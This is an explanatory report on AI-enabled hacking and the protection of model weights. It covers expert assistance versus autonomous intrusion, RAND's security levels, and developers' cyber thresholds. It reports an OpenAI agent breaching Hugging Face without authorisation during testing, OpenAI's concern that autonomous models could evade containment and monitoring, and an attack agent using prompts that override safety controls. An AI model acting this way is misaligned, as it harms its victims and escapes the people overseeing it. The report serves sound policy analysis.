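# Expert assistance and autonomous hacking as separate reasons to protect AI model weights

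## What separates an AI that helps hackers from one that hacks alone, and why guard its weights?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the output. Some of these models are now useful for breaking into computer systems. An AI can help a hacker who directs the work, or it can carry out a whole break-in itself after a person gives it a goal. These two abilities may affect the balance between attackers and defenders by very different amounts, so they may call for different levels of protection against theft, up to the costly security needed to withstand state hacking agencies.

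### What a thief gains over a paying user

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that the weights deserve protection of their own because they hold the results of a developer's spending on data, algorithmic improvements and computing. For computing, RAND cited estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids all these costs. He still needs the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but he may be able to infer it from the weights. He also needs computers to run the model, and RAND put that cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words.

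A paying customer sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, without access to the weights and subject to the developer's safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, divides these safeguards by where they sit. System-level safeguards monitor and filter the model's inputs and outputs. They run on the developer's machines, so a thief who copies the weights leaves them behind. Model-level safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, are part of the weights, so the thief copies them too, but further training can remove them.

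The developer also cannot recall a leaked copy of the weights, whereas it can close a customer's account. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

Criminals already work to evade these controls without stealing any weights. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec described an attack agent that routes its work through other people's exposed AI services and stolen access keys. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, this method shifts the bill to the victim, hides the attacker and helps him avoid a provider's ban for abuse. The agent's captured instructions also included layered prompts meant to override the safety controls of commercial models.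 Hijacked access tends to end, though, because the account holder is paying and may notice the charges. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled cases with fraudulent bills above $100,000 a day, and in the worst of them losses reached $1 million before the cleanup, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. A thief who runs stolen weights on his own machines pays for the hardware and electricity himself, so no account holder can notice the use.

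Stealing a model's weights only helps the thief if the model is better than those anyone can download. RAND leaves openly published models out of its scheme because guarding one copy of the weights has no value once they are public. What a state would gain from stealing a given model depends partly on how much better it is than public models and how long that lead lasts.

Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. The files of a leading model run to terabytes, so copying them is slow and easy to notice, and few people need to read them in full. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast weights with the know-how behind a model, which is spread across code, documents and researchers' memories and can leak in one conversation.

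### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists describe a break-in as a chain of steps, often called the kill chain. Attackers begin with reconnaissance, learning what systems the target runs and where those systems might be weak. They then gain a foothold, usually on one machine or in one account. Next they turn that account's limited rights into an administrator's and move through the network towards the systems they want. Their final objective may be to copy data, lock it for ransom or disrupt whatever the systems control.

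An attacker often has to repeat stages, and a mistake at any point can end the operation if the defender is alert. A model can be strong at one stage and weak at the next, so a high score for finding flaws is poor evidence that it can cross a network unnoticed. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to look for bottlenecks, the steps that slow attackers most, because help with those matters more than help with easy steps.

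### Four degrees of human involvement

| Degree | What the person does | What the model does | What limits the number of operations at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert uplift | Follows instructions with little skill of his own | Supplies missing knowledge, code and troubleshooting | People |
| Expert assistance | Plans, directs and checks as a skilled hacker | Speeds up or improves parts of the work | Skilled people |
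| Supervised agent | Sets the goal, then approves steps or watches and intervenes | Carries out whole stages | People, though each can cover more operations |
| Unattended campaign | Gives a goal | Carries out everything from first access to final objective | Computing power |

Non-expert uplift and expert assistance may involve the same model output but differ in who receives it. A beginner gains an ability he lacked, while an expert saves time on work he could have done anyway and can tell when the model is wrong. Developers' safety rules mostly focus on beginners and fully autonomous attacks. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that these rules generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the greatest harm.

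*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in building, defending and testing software, uses a five-level scale that separates a person "in the loop", who approves each action before the machine executes it, from a person "on the loop", who sets limits in advance and supervises the machine's work within them. People out of the loop find out afterwards what happened, if at all. If a hacker must approve every command, the operation can go only as fast as he can review them. If he only sets limits, he can watch several operations at once.

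An older scale, from *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), is modelled on the levels of self-driving cars. Its six levels run from work without tools, through AI that plans while humans execute, to a system that handles every security task in all conditions without human intervention. In June 2025 the paper called that top level an aspirational goal. It still classed the open-source framework CAI, which combines several specialised agents under a human supervisor, as semi-autonomous, because complex situations required human strategic judgement. A model can run an unattended campaign without reaching the top level. It only has to complete one intrusion on one poorly defended network with nobody directing it, even if it would fail against most other targets.

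### The test: people or computing power

What limits the number of operations an attacker can run at once is a better guide to how autonomous an attack is than whether a human was present, since someone always chose the goal or started the program. The Frontier Model Forum makes this distinction, noting that operators' expertise and availability limit human-assisted attacks, whereas fully autonomous systems could work continuously on many targets at once.

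The practical test for an AI that hacks alone is whether a group using it could double its operations by doubling its computing, without hiring anyone. Suppose the group has H hours of skilled labour a week and a computing budget of C, and each operation takes h hours a week and c of the budget. The number of operations it can run at once is the smaller of H/h and C/c. To use invented figures, ten hackers working 40 hours a week have 400 hours, so they can run ten operations that each take 40 hours a week. Assistance that halves the labour lets them run 20, and an agent that needs two hours of supervision a week for each operation lets them run 200, provided they can pay for the computing. In all of these cases, another operation requires more of somebody's time. When h falls to nearly zero, H/h exceeds any practical number of operations, and only the computing budget limits how many the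 group can run.

By the same arithmetic, people may still limit output even when most of the work is automated. If an agent does nine-tenths of the work and a person must do the last tenth, that person's output rises at most tenfold, however fast the agent is.

A hacking campaign that began on 25 September 2026 was close to fully autonomous. According to Albeu's *AI agents attacked more than 1,200 websites with just a few instructions*, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used instructions of under 100 characters each to direct AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites. Fagerland put the cost at about $5,000 in tokens, or roughly $50 per successful breach, which implies about 100 breaches. The agents spent some 23 hours on each breach, or around 2,300 hours in total. That is more than a year of full-time work for one person, and the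 hacker did almost none of it. He could have attacked more sites by buying more tokens.

Reuters could not determine whether the agents had stolen any data. One victim, the appliance maker SharkNinja, said that the affected site held only product support information, and the machinery maker Deere found no evidence that anyone had reached sensitive data. The campaign passes the test for numbers, but there is little evidence that it reached a final objective.

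In November 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group made a stronger claim, which Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. According to Otto, the hackers' tools succeeded on their own but left conspicuous traces. Google judged that such tools "currently trade stealth for velocity". The system, called exploit_agent, compared software before and after each security update to identify the flaw the update had repaired, then wrote and launched attacks on it. TechRadar adds that scripts on the same server handled later steps, including mapping the victim's internal network. RAND ranks flaws that already have a repair as the easiest to obtain and the least valuable. Attacks on them work only against owners who have not yet updated.

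Both cases show that the number of operations and the difficulty of the target are separate. An attack can need no people and still fail against a hardened target, meaning a system that its owners patch, monitor and defend to a high standard. A claim that an attack was fully autonomous is therefore incomplete without a description of the target.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) examines why the shortage of experts matters beyond ordinary crime. States have long described cyber weapons as strategic but have mostly used them tactically. Sulmeyer argues that this is because attackers struggle to predict effects, work through complex classification structures and assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. He expects AI, especially AI that can pursue goals by itself, to relieve mainly the shortage of experts, which he thinks has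 held back strategic results the most. He argues for this view but does not measure it, and the other two obstacles would largely remain.

### A model that finds the way in and leaves the rest to people

Some models fall between expert assistance and autonomous hacking. Suppose a model can find an unknown flaw in widely used software and write working code to exploit it without human help, but cannot run a campaign. Skilled hackers still have to choose the victims, use the flaw, move through the network and steal what they want. The model is providing expert assistance to the operation as a whole, because the number of campaigns still depends on the number of hackers. But its search for flaws is autonomous, because doubling the computing power roughly doubles the amount of searching.

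The mixed case matters because attackers can reuse such flaws. Specialists call a flaw a zero-day when the people who could fix it do not know about it. RAND points out that a zero-day in common software can be used in many operations, so once an attacker has paid to find it, each further use may cost very little. RAND therefore lists "direct access to zero-days at scale" as a method of attack distinct from finding individual ones. A model that finds zero-days alone could give an ordinary team of hackers a stock of entry points that only large organisations could previously build up. The team would still have too few people for the work after first access.

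Known flaws can produce a milder version of the same pattern. In August 2026 attackers used two linked flaws in PaperCut print servers to hit hundreds of organisations, starting four days after the flaws became public. TechRadar reports that GreyNoise, a company that monitors attack traffic, thought the attacker had probably used AI tools to build and test the exploits and to assemble a target list.

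Nearly every member company of the Frontier Model Forum treats the discovery of zero-days as a separate marker. This is sensible because a rule with only two categories, "helps humans" and "attacks alone", would force a model that can find zero-days into one of them.

### "Autonomous" as an ability

In this report, "autonomous" describes a model's ability to carry out an intrusion from first access to final objective, given only a goal. It does not imply that the model has escaped its owner's control. A criminal, a state that has stolen the weights or the developer's own testers may supply the goal, and a model with this ability may also break into something that nobody told it to attack.

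The last of these has happened. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed an intrusion into its systems that was "driven, end-to-end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The agent was OpenAI's, and it breached Hugging Face during security testing rather than after a theft, according to *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026).

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats the two dangers separately. Misuse covers people who do harm with a model's abilities, whether the developer has deployed the model or somebody has taken a copy. Misalignment covers harm that comes from the model's own tendencies. Google notes that protecting weights against copying and tampering generally helps against both. This protection is the main barrier against a thief, since almost none of the developer's other safeguards apply to a stolen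 copy. By contrast, the agent that broke into Hugging Face was running on its developer's behalf, and stopping it required limits on what it could reach and people watching what it did.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

A claim that model weights are secure against theft means little unless it specifies the attacker. RAND therefore defined five grades of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced both sets of definitions and based their own levels for algorithmic know-how on them.

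| Attacker | Typical example | People and time | Budget for one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
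| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state service | 100 people in varied professions, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

An insider, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, has far less money and skill than a syndicate but starts with access. RAND put insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes a comparable investment. Attackers in the two highest grades also have advantages that money does not readily buy: legal cover, the ability to intercept communications and, at OC5, access built up over decades.

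State-level protection means SL4 or SL5. RAND defines SL4 as a system that can "likely thwart" most standard operations by leading state services. At this level the defender no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. It isolates the machines that store the weights, uses hardware to limit the outflow of data, and maintains four independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3. Because the weights take up terabytes, limiting the outflow makes them slow to steal. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought they were incredibly useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

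RAND defines SL5 more tentatively, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. It calls for eight independent security layers and, except where the model is serving users, storing the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Some of the experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everybody. The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels.

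Defences that stop "most" operations can also fail, particularly against an attacker who can try again. The leading states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though that total covers all their targets. If a developer's defences stopped 95 per cent of such operations and a state made twenty independent attempts, there would be about a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

A model that hacks alone complicates RAND's scale, which measures attackers largely by the number of people they have. A small gang with enough computing power could in principle use such a model to do the work of RAND's ten professionals, or of many more. But it would still lack a state's legal cover, agents inside companies and taps on communication lines, so extra digital labour moves an attacker only part of the way up the scale.

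RAND's security levels match security measures to the attackers they would probably stop. RAND left developers and policymakers to decide which model abilities call for which level.

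## Where do developers' safety rules draw the line, and what security does each side trigger?

AI developers write their own safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities and set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company's rules require stronger safeguards or security. A company could set one threshold for expert assistance and another for autonomous hacking, then guard the weights more strictly for whichever it feared more. Google once had separate cyber thresholds for autonomy and for help to attackers, but it recommended the same security for both and later merged them. OpenAI's cyber thresholds mostly describe automated hacking. The company appears to have published no security standard for its highest level, which one of its models reached in September 2026.

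### Google: from two thresholds to one

Google published version 1.0 of its framework in May 2024 and had revised it three times by April 2026.

| Version | Threshold for autonomy | Threshold for help to attackers | Recommended weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Fully automates opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations | Enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks | None assigned |
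| 2.0, February 2025 | Drastically cuts the cost of end-to-end attacks on poorly defended organisations | Cuts the overall cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less | SL2 for both |
| 3.0, September 2025 | None | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | SL2 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | None | Unchanged | SL2+ |

In version 1.0 of Google's safety rules, the two cyber thresholds differed in the target as well as the degree of automation. The autonomy threshold covered attacks on weak targets. Google noted that people with limited expertise could already carry these out, and it expected automation to make them cheaper and more numerous. The "cyber enablement" threshold covered attacks that take expertise at many stages, such as those that disrupt national infrastructure. Google thought a model good at writing, programming and using tools could help an amateur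 through the difficult stages. The two thresholds therefore covered autonomous hacking and help for amateurs, but not help for experts. In biology, Google did set a threshold for models that help people with doctorates develop new threats.

Google listed five levels of weight security, from ordinary industry practice to a system in which staff generally cannot reach the weights even when several of them act together. It did not yet say which level a model would need after crossing either threshold. If a model came close to a threshold before the right protection was ready, Google would hold back deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise tests.

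In version 2.0 of its safety rules, Google DeepMind (2025) rewrote both thresholds around the cost of attacks. The first now covered models that could make attacks on weak targets drastically cheaper. Full automation was only one example, so an agent under light human supervision could also qualify. The second, now called "cyber uplift", no longer mentioned amateurs. It moved closer to expert assistance by focusing on fairly well-resourced groups that could attack critical businesses, governments and infrastructure more often because each attack took fewer resources.

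It is hard for assistance to cut an attack's overall cost tenfold, though. If skilled labour makes up a share s of the cost, and a model makes that labour k times as productive without changing the other costs, the attack's cost falls to (1 − s) + s/k of the original. If labour is 80 per cent of the cost and the model doubles the hackers' speed, the cost falls by 40 per cent. Even if the model made the labour free, the cost would fall only fivefold. If labour is 95 per cent of the cost, the hackers would have to work 19 times as fast to reach the threshold. A model could also reach it by reducing the other costs, for example by finding flaws that the attackers would otherwise have had to buy. But a tool that only made good hackers two or three times faster would fall well short of the threshold.

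Google DeepMind gave nearly the same reason at both thresholds for stopping at SL2, the RAND level meant to withstand a capable professional working alone. It accepted that stolen weights could let attackers run automated attacks at scale, or hit important targets more often. But it thought cyber defence might improve as models reached these levels, which left the net harm of a theft "relatively ambiguous". It saw that uncertainty as a reason against stricter security, which would slow innovation.

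In the same document, Google DeepMind recommended SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI development and SL4 for one that fully automates it at a competitive cost. It reasoned that a thief with enough computing power could use the fully automating model to reach far more dangerous abilities in a short time, perhaps with no effective defence against them. Automation did not raise the recommended security level in cyber, because the laboratory expected defenders to benefit from the same progress.

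Version 3.0 dropped the autonomy threshold, and Google gave no reason in the framework. A plausible reason is that both thresholds recommended the same security, so having two made no practical difference to how Google guarded the weights. The remaining threshold measures harm compared with a world without generative AI, and does not mention cost, automation or the attacker's skill. A model that hacks on its own can still cross it, because whoever launches the model has received a great deal of help.

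The merger probably changed how the rules treat large numbers of small attacks. The September 2026 campaign against more than 1,200 websites is close to what the 2024 autonomy threshold described. Investigators have found little evidence that it caused serious damage, so a model that could run such campaigns, but nothing worse, might not cross the version 3.0 threshold.

Google also changed its argument for SL2. It wrote that well-resourced states might want models that greatly assist cyber attacks, but that automated defence and social adaptation "as a response to exfiltration" (theft of the weights) probably made higher security not worth the harm to innovation. For biological and chemical weapons, Google argued for SL2 on the grounds that the people a model would help most have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it from a developer with that level of protection. That argument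 doesn't work for cyber, because states are interested in such models and unusually good at stealing them. Google's case for SL2 in cyber therefore depends on how well defenders would adapt, which is a question about the offense-defense balance.

Version 3.1 raised the recommendation to a new level, SL2+, which takes SL2 as its base and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. Google gives examples such as:

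- dedicated teams for insider risk, and background checks on staff with sensitive access
- inspection of training data for signs of tampering
- sealed-off environments for processing untrusted inputs
- mock attacks that imitate well-resourced groups
- an incident response service that runs day and night.

SL2+ is meant to stop the same kinds of attacker as RAND's SL3, but Google ranks it below its own SL3. Google's SL3 adds measures to prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone, harden the infrastructure and stop data from leaving. SL2+ is still not meant to stop states, and Google repeated its 2025 argument for going no further in cyber. Google also assigned SL2+ to its thresholds for mass-casualty weapons and harmful manipulation, so the increase does not reflect a new view of hacking in particular.

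These recommendations are less binding on Google than the table suggests. The company describes them as the minimum the whole industry should apply, and says its own security may often exceed them. But it may accept less than it recommends if its security matches that of other developers with similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google also expects the recommendations to have little social value unless all leading developers follow them.

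### OpenAI: automated attacks at both levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025 version) covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two cyber thresholds, High for abilities that significantly increase existing dangers and Critical for those that create new dangers with no ready precedent.

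OpenAI classes a model as High in cyber if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations. The first is autonomous intrusion, while the second also covers a model that finds flaws by itself and leaves the rest of the break-in to people.

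Neither example involves expert assistance. OpenAI introduces them with "including", so other ways of removing a bottleneck could also count, and a model that made scarce experts vastly more productive could in theory be High. The framework doesn't specify how much faster the experts would have to become. OpenAI's explanation of the danger also concerns automation, since it fears that a greater volume of existing attacks could upset the balance between offence and defence.

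A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With suitable tools, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turn them into working exploits "without human intervention".
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI thinks such a model could let a single actor cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. It considers operations that use new flaws or methods the most serious, because they are rare and hard to predict.

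OpenAI's cyber thresholds separate High from Critical by the difficulty of the target and the novelty of the attack. This is not the line between assistance and autonomy, because a model that automates whole operations against moderately defended targets is already High. In biology, a model is Critical if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's cyber thresholds have no equivalent test for help to experts, and the company gives no reason for the difference.

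OpenAI treats general autonomy separately. It lists "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions such as a cyber attack without human direction, as a research subject rather than a threshold. Its main worry here is that a model with both this ability and strong hacking skills could get around the controls OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it.

#### What each level requires

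For a High model, OpenAI requires staff to use multi-factor authentication and gives them only the access their work requires. It also separates and encrypts its systems in layers, has several people approve changes to critical infrastructure, checks its suppliers, and keeps staff on call at all hours to respond to alarms. Outside auditors test the controls. OpenAI aligns these practices with general information security standards such as ISO 27001, but it does not name a RAND level or say which attackers the practices should stop, so outsiders cannot tell from the list whether High security is nearer to SL2 or SL3.

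OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, and it committed to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had. Critical models also need protection during development, whether or not the company plans to release them. In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it built one.

The commitments also depend on what competitors do. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements. It would have to judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

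OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document, covers the company's legal duties under Californian and European rules. It uses three cyber tiers and a much lower bar for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat most of the wording of High and Critical, except that Tier 2 refers to the help a model gives to "small organizations". Tier 1, the lowest, can include material technical help to active hacking operations that use known methods, so a good deal of expert assistance would fall there. The general protections OpenAI lists for unreleased weights include encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, approval by more than one person and detailed access logs.

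### Astra and the missing Critical standard

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rules in August 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in a coming model called Astra. It had come to that conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

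OpenAI said it was introducing "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" as part of stricter security for its most capable models. It gave no further detail about how it would protect the weights. Other measures included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and monitoring of Astra's actions. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

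OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. All work involving Astra now required the strictest security, and a significant number of tasks were on hold until they met that standard.

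Most of the controls that OpenAI described in that post protect the outside world from the model. The company defined security measures as those that "limit what AI systems can access or affect". It isolated programs that run model-written code, and arranged its networks so that one compromised program could not by itself reach the internet. This emphasis is understandable, since OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. Some of these controls also hinder thieves. For example, reducing standing access rights limits what a hacker can reach with a stolen password. But a state may also recruit an employee with legitimate access, and isolating the model does little to stop that person.

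On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Its announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), named two ways in which such a model could cause severe cyber harm. Malicious people could use it, or it could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The post discussed safeguards against both, including refusals, abuse detection and automatic monitoring. It did not list theft of the weights as a third way, although these safeguards would do little to restrain a thief with his own copy.

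OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) lists checkpoint encryption among the steps it took to secure development. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, so a stolen checkpoint can be nearly as useful as the finished model. Encryption protects stored copies from a thief who cannot also get the keys. It does not by itself protect weights that are decrypted to run the model, and OpenAI has not said publicly how it protects Astra's weights at that stage.

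These announcements name controls, but none sets a security standard for Critical models comparable to the list for High. On 18 August OpenAI still described its new framework as future work, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. No finished version appears to be public. In November OpenAI announced another internal security exercise, in which researchers from the firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in the company's defences. The exercise may well improve security, but it does not show outsiders what level of security a Critical model requires.

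It is hard to judge whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. It paused some training, continued smaller runs and restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it formally placed Astra at Critical. OpenAI said the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. Its framework required it to specify a standard but did not expressly require it to publish one, so it may have met the condition internally. Outsiders cannot tell from the published documents whether it did, or whether the standard would stop a state attacker.

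The designation also rests on only part of the Critical definition. OpenAI explained that Astra could find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", which matches the first condition, on zero-days. Its evidence included working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The explanation did not claim that Astra could plan and complete a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a goal alone. On this published account, the first Critical model can give skilled hackers new ways into systems but may still need them for the rest of an operation.

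OpenAI's explanation is also looser than the threshold. A person can intervene several times in a task without guiding each step, so a supervised agent might fit the explanation but not meet the framework's requirement of no human intervention. This would not matter if both sides of the line called for the same protection, but if only unattended hacking called for state-level protection, a developer would have to say how much supervision an agent can have and still count as autonomous.

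### Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Four other large developers draw the line in different places. Their documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*. The table describes the 2025 editions. Companies revise these documents often, so later editions may differ.

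| Developer | Cyber threshold | Side of the line | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No formal threshold. The company kept under review any ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Both | None triggered by cyber ability alone |
| Meta | Automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, or automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days | Autonomous | At the top level, access for only a few experts and protection against theft as far as is feasible and commercially practicable |
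| Microsoft | A scale of help to attackers, with a Critical level that extends to highly skilled ones | Includes expert assistance | At Critical, its strongest safeguards, probably including hardened workstations and physical limits on data leaving the network |
| Amazon | Help that lets a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Uplift, with automated exploitation | Measures against unauthorised access, with no RAND level |

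Meta's approach comes closest to a rule based on autonomy. Meta starts from the attacks it wants to prevent and assesses how much a model contributes to them. If the model would uniquely enable one of these attacks and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough, it stops development. If the model would help substantially without making the attack possible, it falls into a lower category, and Meta keeps it in-house and restricts access to the core research team. Expert assistance would normally fall into this lower category.

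Microsoft is the exception among these companies because its Critical level for cyber takes highly skilled attackers into account. The security measures it lists as likely requirements for that level also come closer to state-level protection than Google's SL2+ does. They include physical limits on the flow of data out of a network, which RAND associates with SL4. However, Microsoft said that the security practices for such models still needed more work.

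### Why skilled attackers fall into a gap

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported a pattern in which thresholds cover help for amateurs and full automation but leave out highly skilled attackers. Google's 2024 thresholds fit this pattern exactly, and OpenAI's fit it on the autonomous side. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version is a partial exception because it addressed fairly well-resourced attackers, but it lasted only until September.

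OpenAI tracks an ability only if it makes possible an outcome that nobody could achieve with the tools of 2021, but it counts an outcome as new if the scale, the cost or the type of attacker is new. A state that could run ten times as many skilled operations with the same staff would therefore produce a new outcome under these rules, even if each break-in looked like past ones. So the rules do not support a developer who defends the gap simply by arguing that expert hackers can already break into most things and that a model's help adds little.

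The gap probably exists partly because expert assistance is harder to measure than autonomy. A developer can test autonomy by putting a model in a cyber range, a simulated network, and measuring what it achieves without help. Testing expert assistance requires skilled hackers as test subjects, with some working without the model for comparison. They are scarce and expensive, and their results vary. For Astra, OpenAI's announcement reported benchmarks and expert-led tests of what the model could find and exploit, but no comparison of hackers working with and without it.

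This gap affects decisions about protecting weights. Modest security is enough to keep a model from amateurs, which is how Google justified SL2 for its biological threshold. But a highly skilled user may work for a state that may be able to steal the model. A threshold for expert assistance would therefore force a developer to decide how much security it needs against those same experts.

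## How much does AI speed up human hackers?

To set a threshold for expert assistance, a developer would need to know how much faster skilled hackers work with a model. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial that measures this over a whole intrusion. The largest trial of AI help with hacking tested people below expert level, and most of the gains it found could have been due to chance. The closest study of experts covered one skill and older models, and it found almost no gain for them. A company that runs hacking contests has reported much larger gains for elite teams, but those teams chose whether to use AI.

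### How an uplift trial works

In AI research, "uplift" usually means a change in what people can do, or how well they do it, caused by access to AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). The strongest way to measure it is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign some volunteers to use an AI model and others to a control group without it. Both groups attempt the same tasks. Random assignment tends to spread skill and motivation evenly between the groups, so a clear difference in their results probably comes from the AI.

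Researchers can compare the share of people who finish a task, and the time they take, with and without AI. If the share rises from 30 per cent to 48 per cent, the gain is 18 percentage points. If people need 220 minutes without AI and 100 minutes with it, they work 2.2 times as fast. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time when the AI has no effect. A result that is not statistically significant may mean that the AI does not help, or that the trial had too few people to show that it does.

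Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) used a weaker design to test the company's Llama 3 405B model with 62 employees. Half were experts in offensive security, the authorised hacking of systems to find their weaknesses. Each person worked for an hour with a search engine, then for another hour with the search engine and the model. Since everyone used the model second, the design could not separate the model's help from what people had learned in the first hour. Of the 141 people who volunteered, 97 were eligible and 62 finished.

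### RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial with people below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which gave hacking challenges to 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants had access to AI. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They formed three attack chains, each a series of questions that led through an attack from beginning to end.

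Participants had eight hours, and those in the AI group used the models as chatbots, which answered questions but left the work to the person. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers reported results separately for novices and for "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

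| Outcome with AI, compared with the control group | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Share completing the easiest attack chain | 18 percentage points higher | 5 percentage points higher |
| Share completing the harder chains | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI |
| Speed, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

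The gains in completing whole chains were generally statistically insignificant, and so were both speed figures. The trial's evidence that AI made people faster is therefore no stronger than its evidence that AI made them more likely to succeed.

Another weakness of the speed figures is that they cover only people who completed a challenge, so random assignment no longer ensures that the two groups are alike. AI may have helped some weaker participants finish who would otherwise have given up. If those participants were slow, the AI group's average would understate how much the models helped. And if only a few people finished a challenge, one or two of them could change the ratio a great deal.

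A rough calculation shows that a trial of this size can establish little. Suppose novices made up half of the 157 participants, they all attempted the easiest chain and about half of them completed it. There would then be about 39 novices with AI and 39 without, and the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true gains reasonably consistent with the data) would run from about −4 to +40 points. Even if the true gain were 18 points, such a trial would produce a significant result only about one time in three. To detect a true gain of 5 points four times in five, researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group.

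The trial therefore does not rule out that chatbots gave useful help with easy attacks. It is better evidence against a large effect on difficult attacks, because almost nobody finished the harder chains even with a model.

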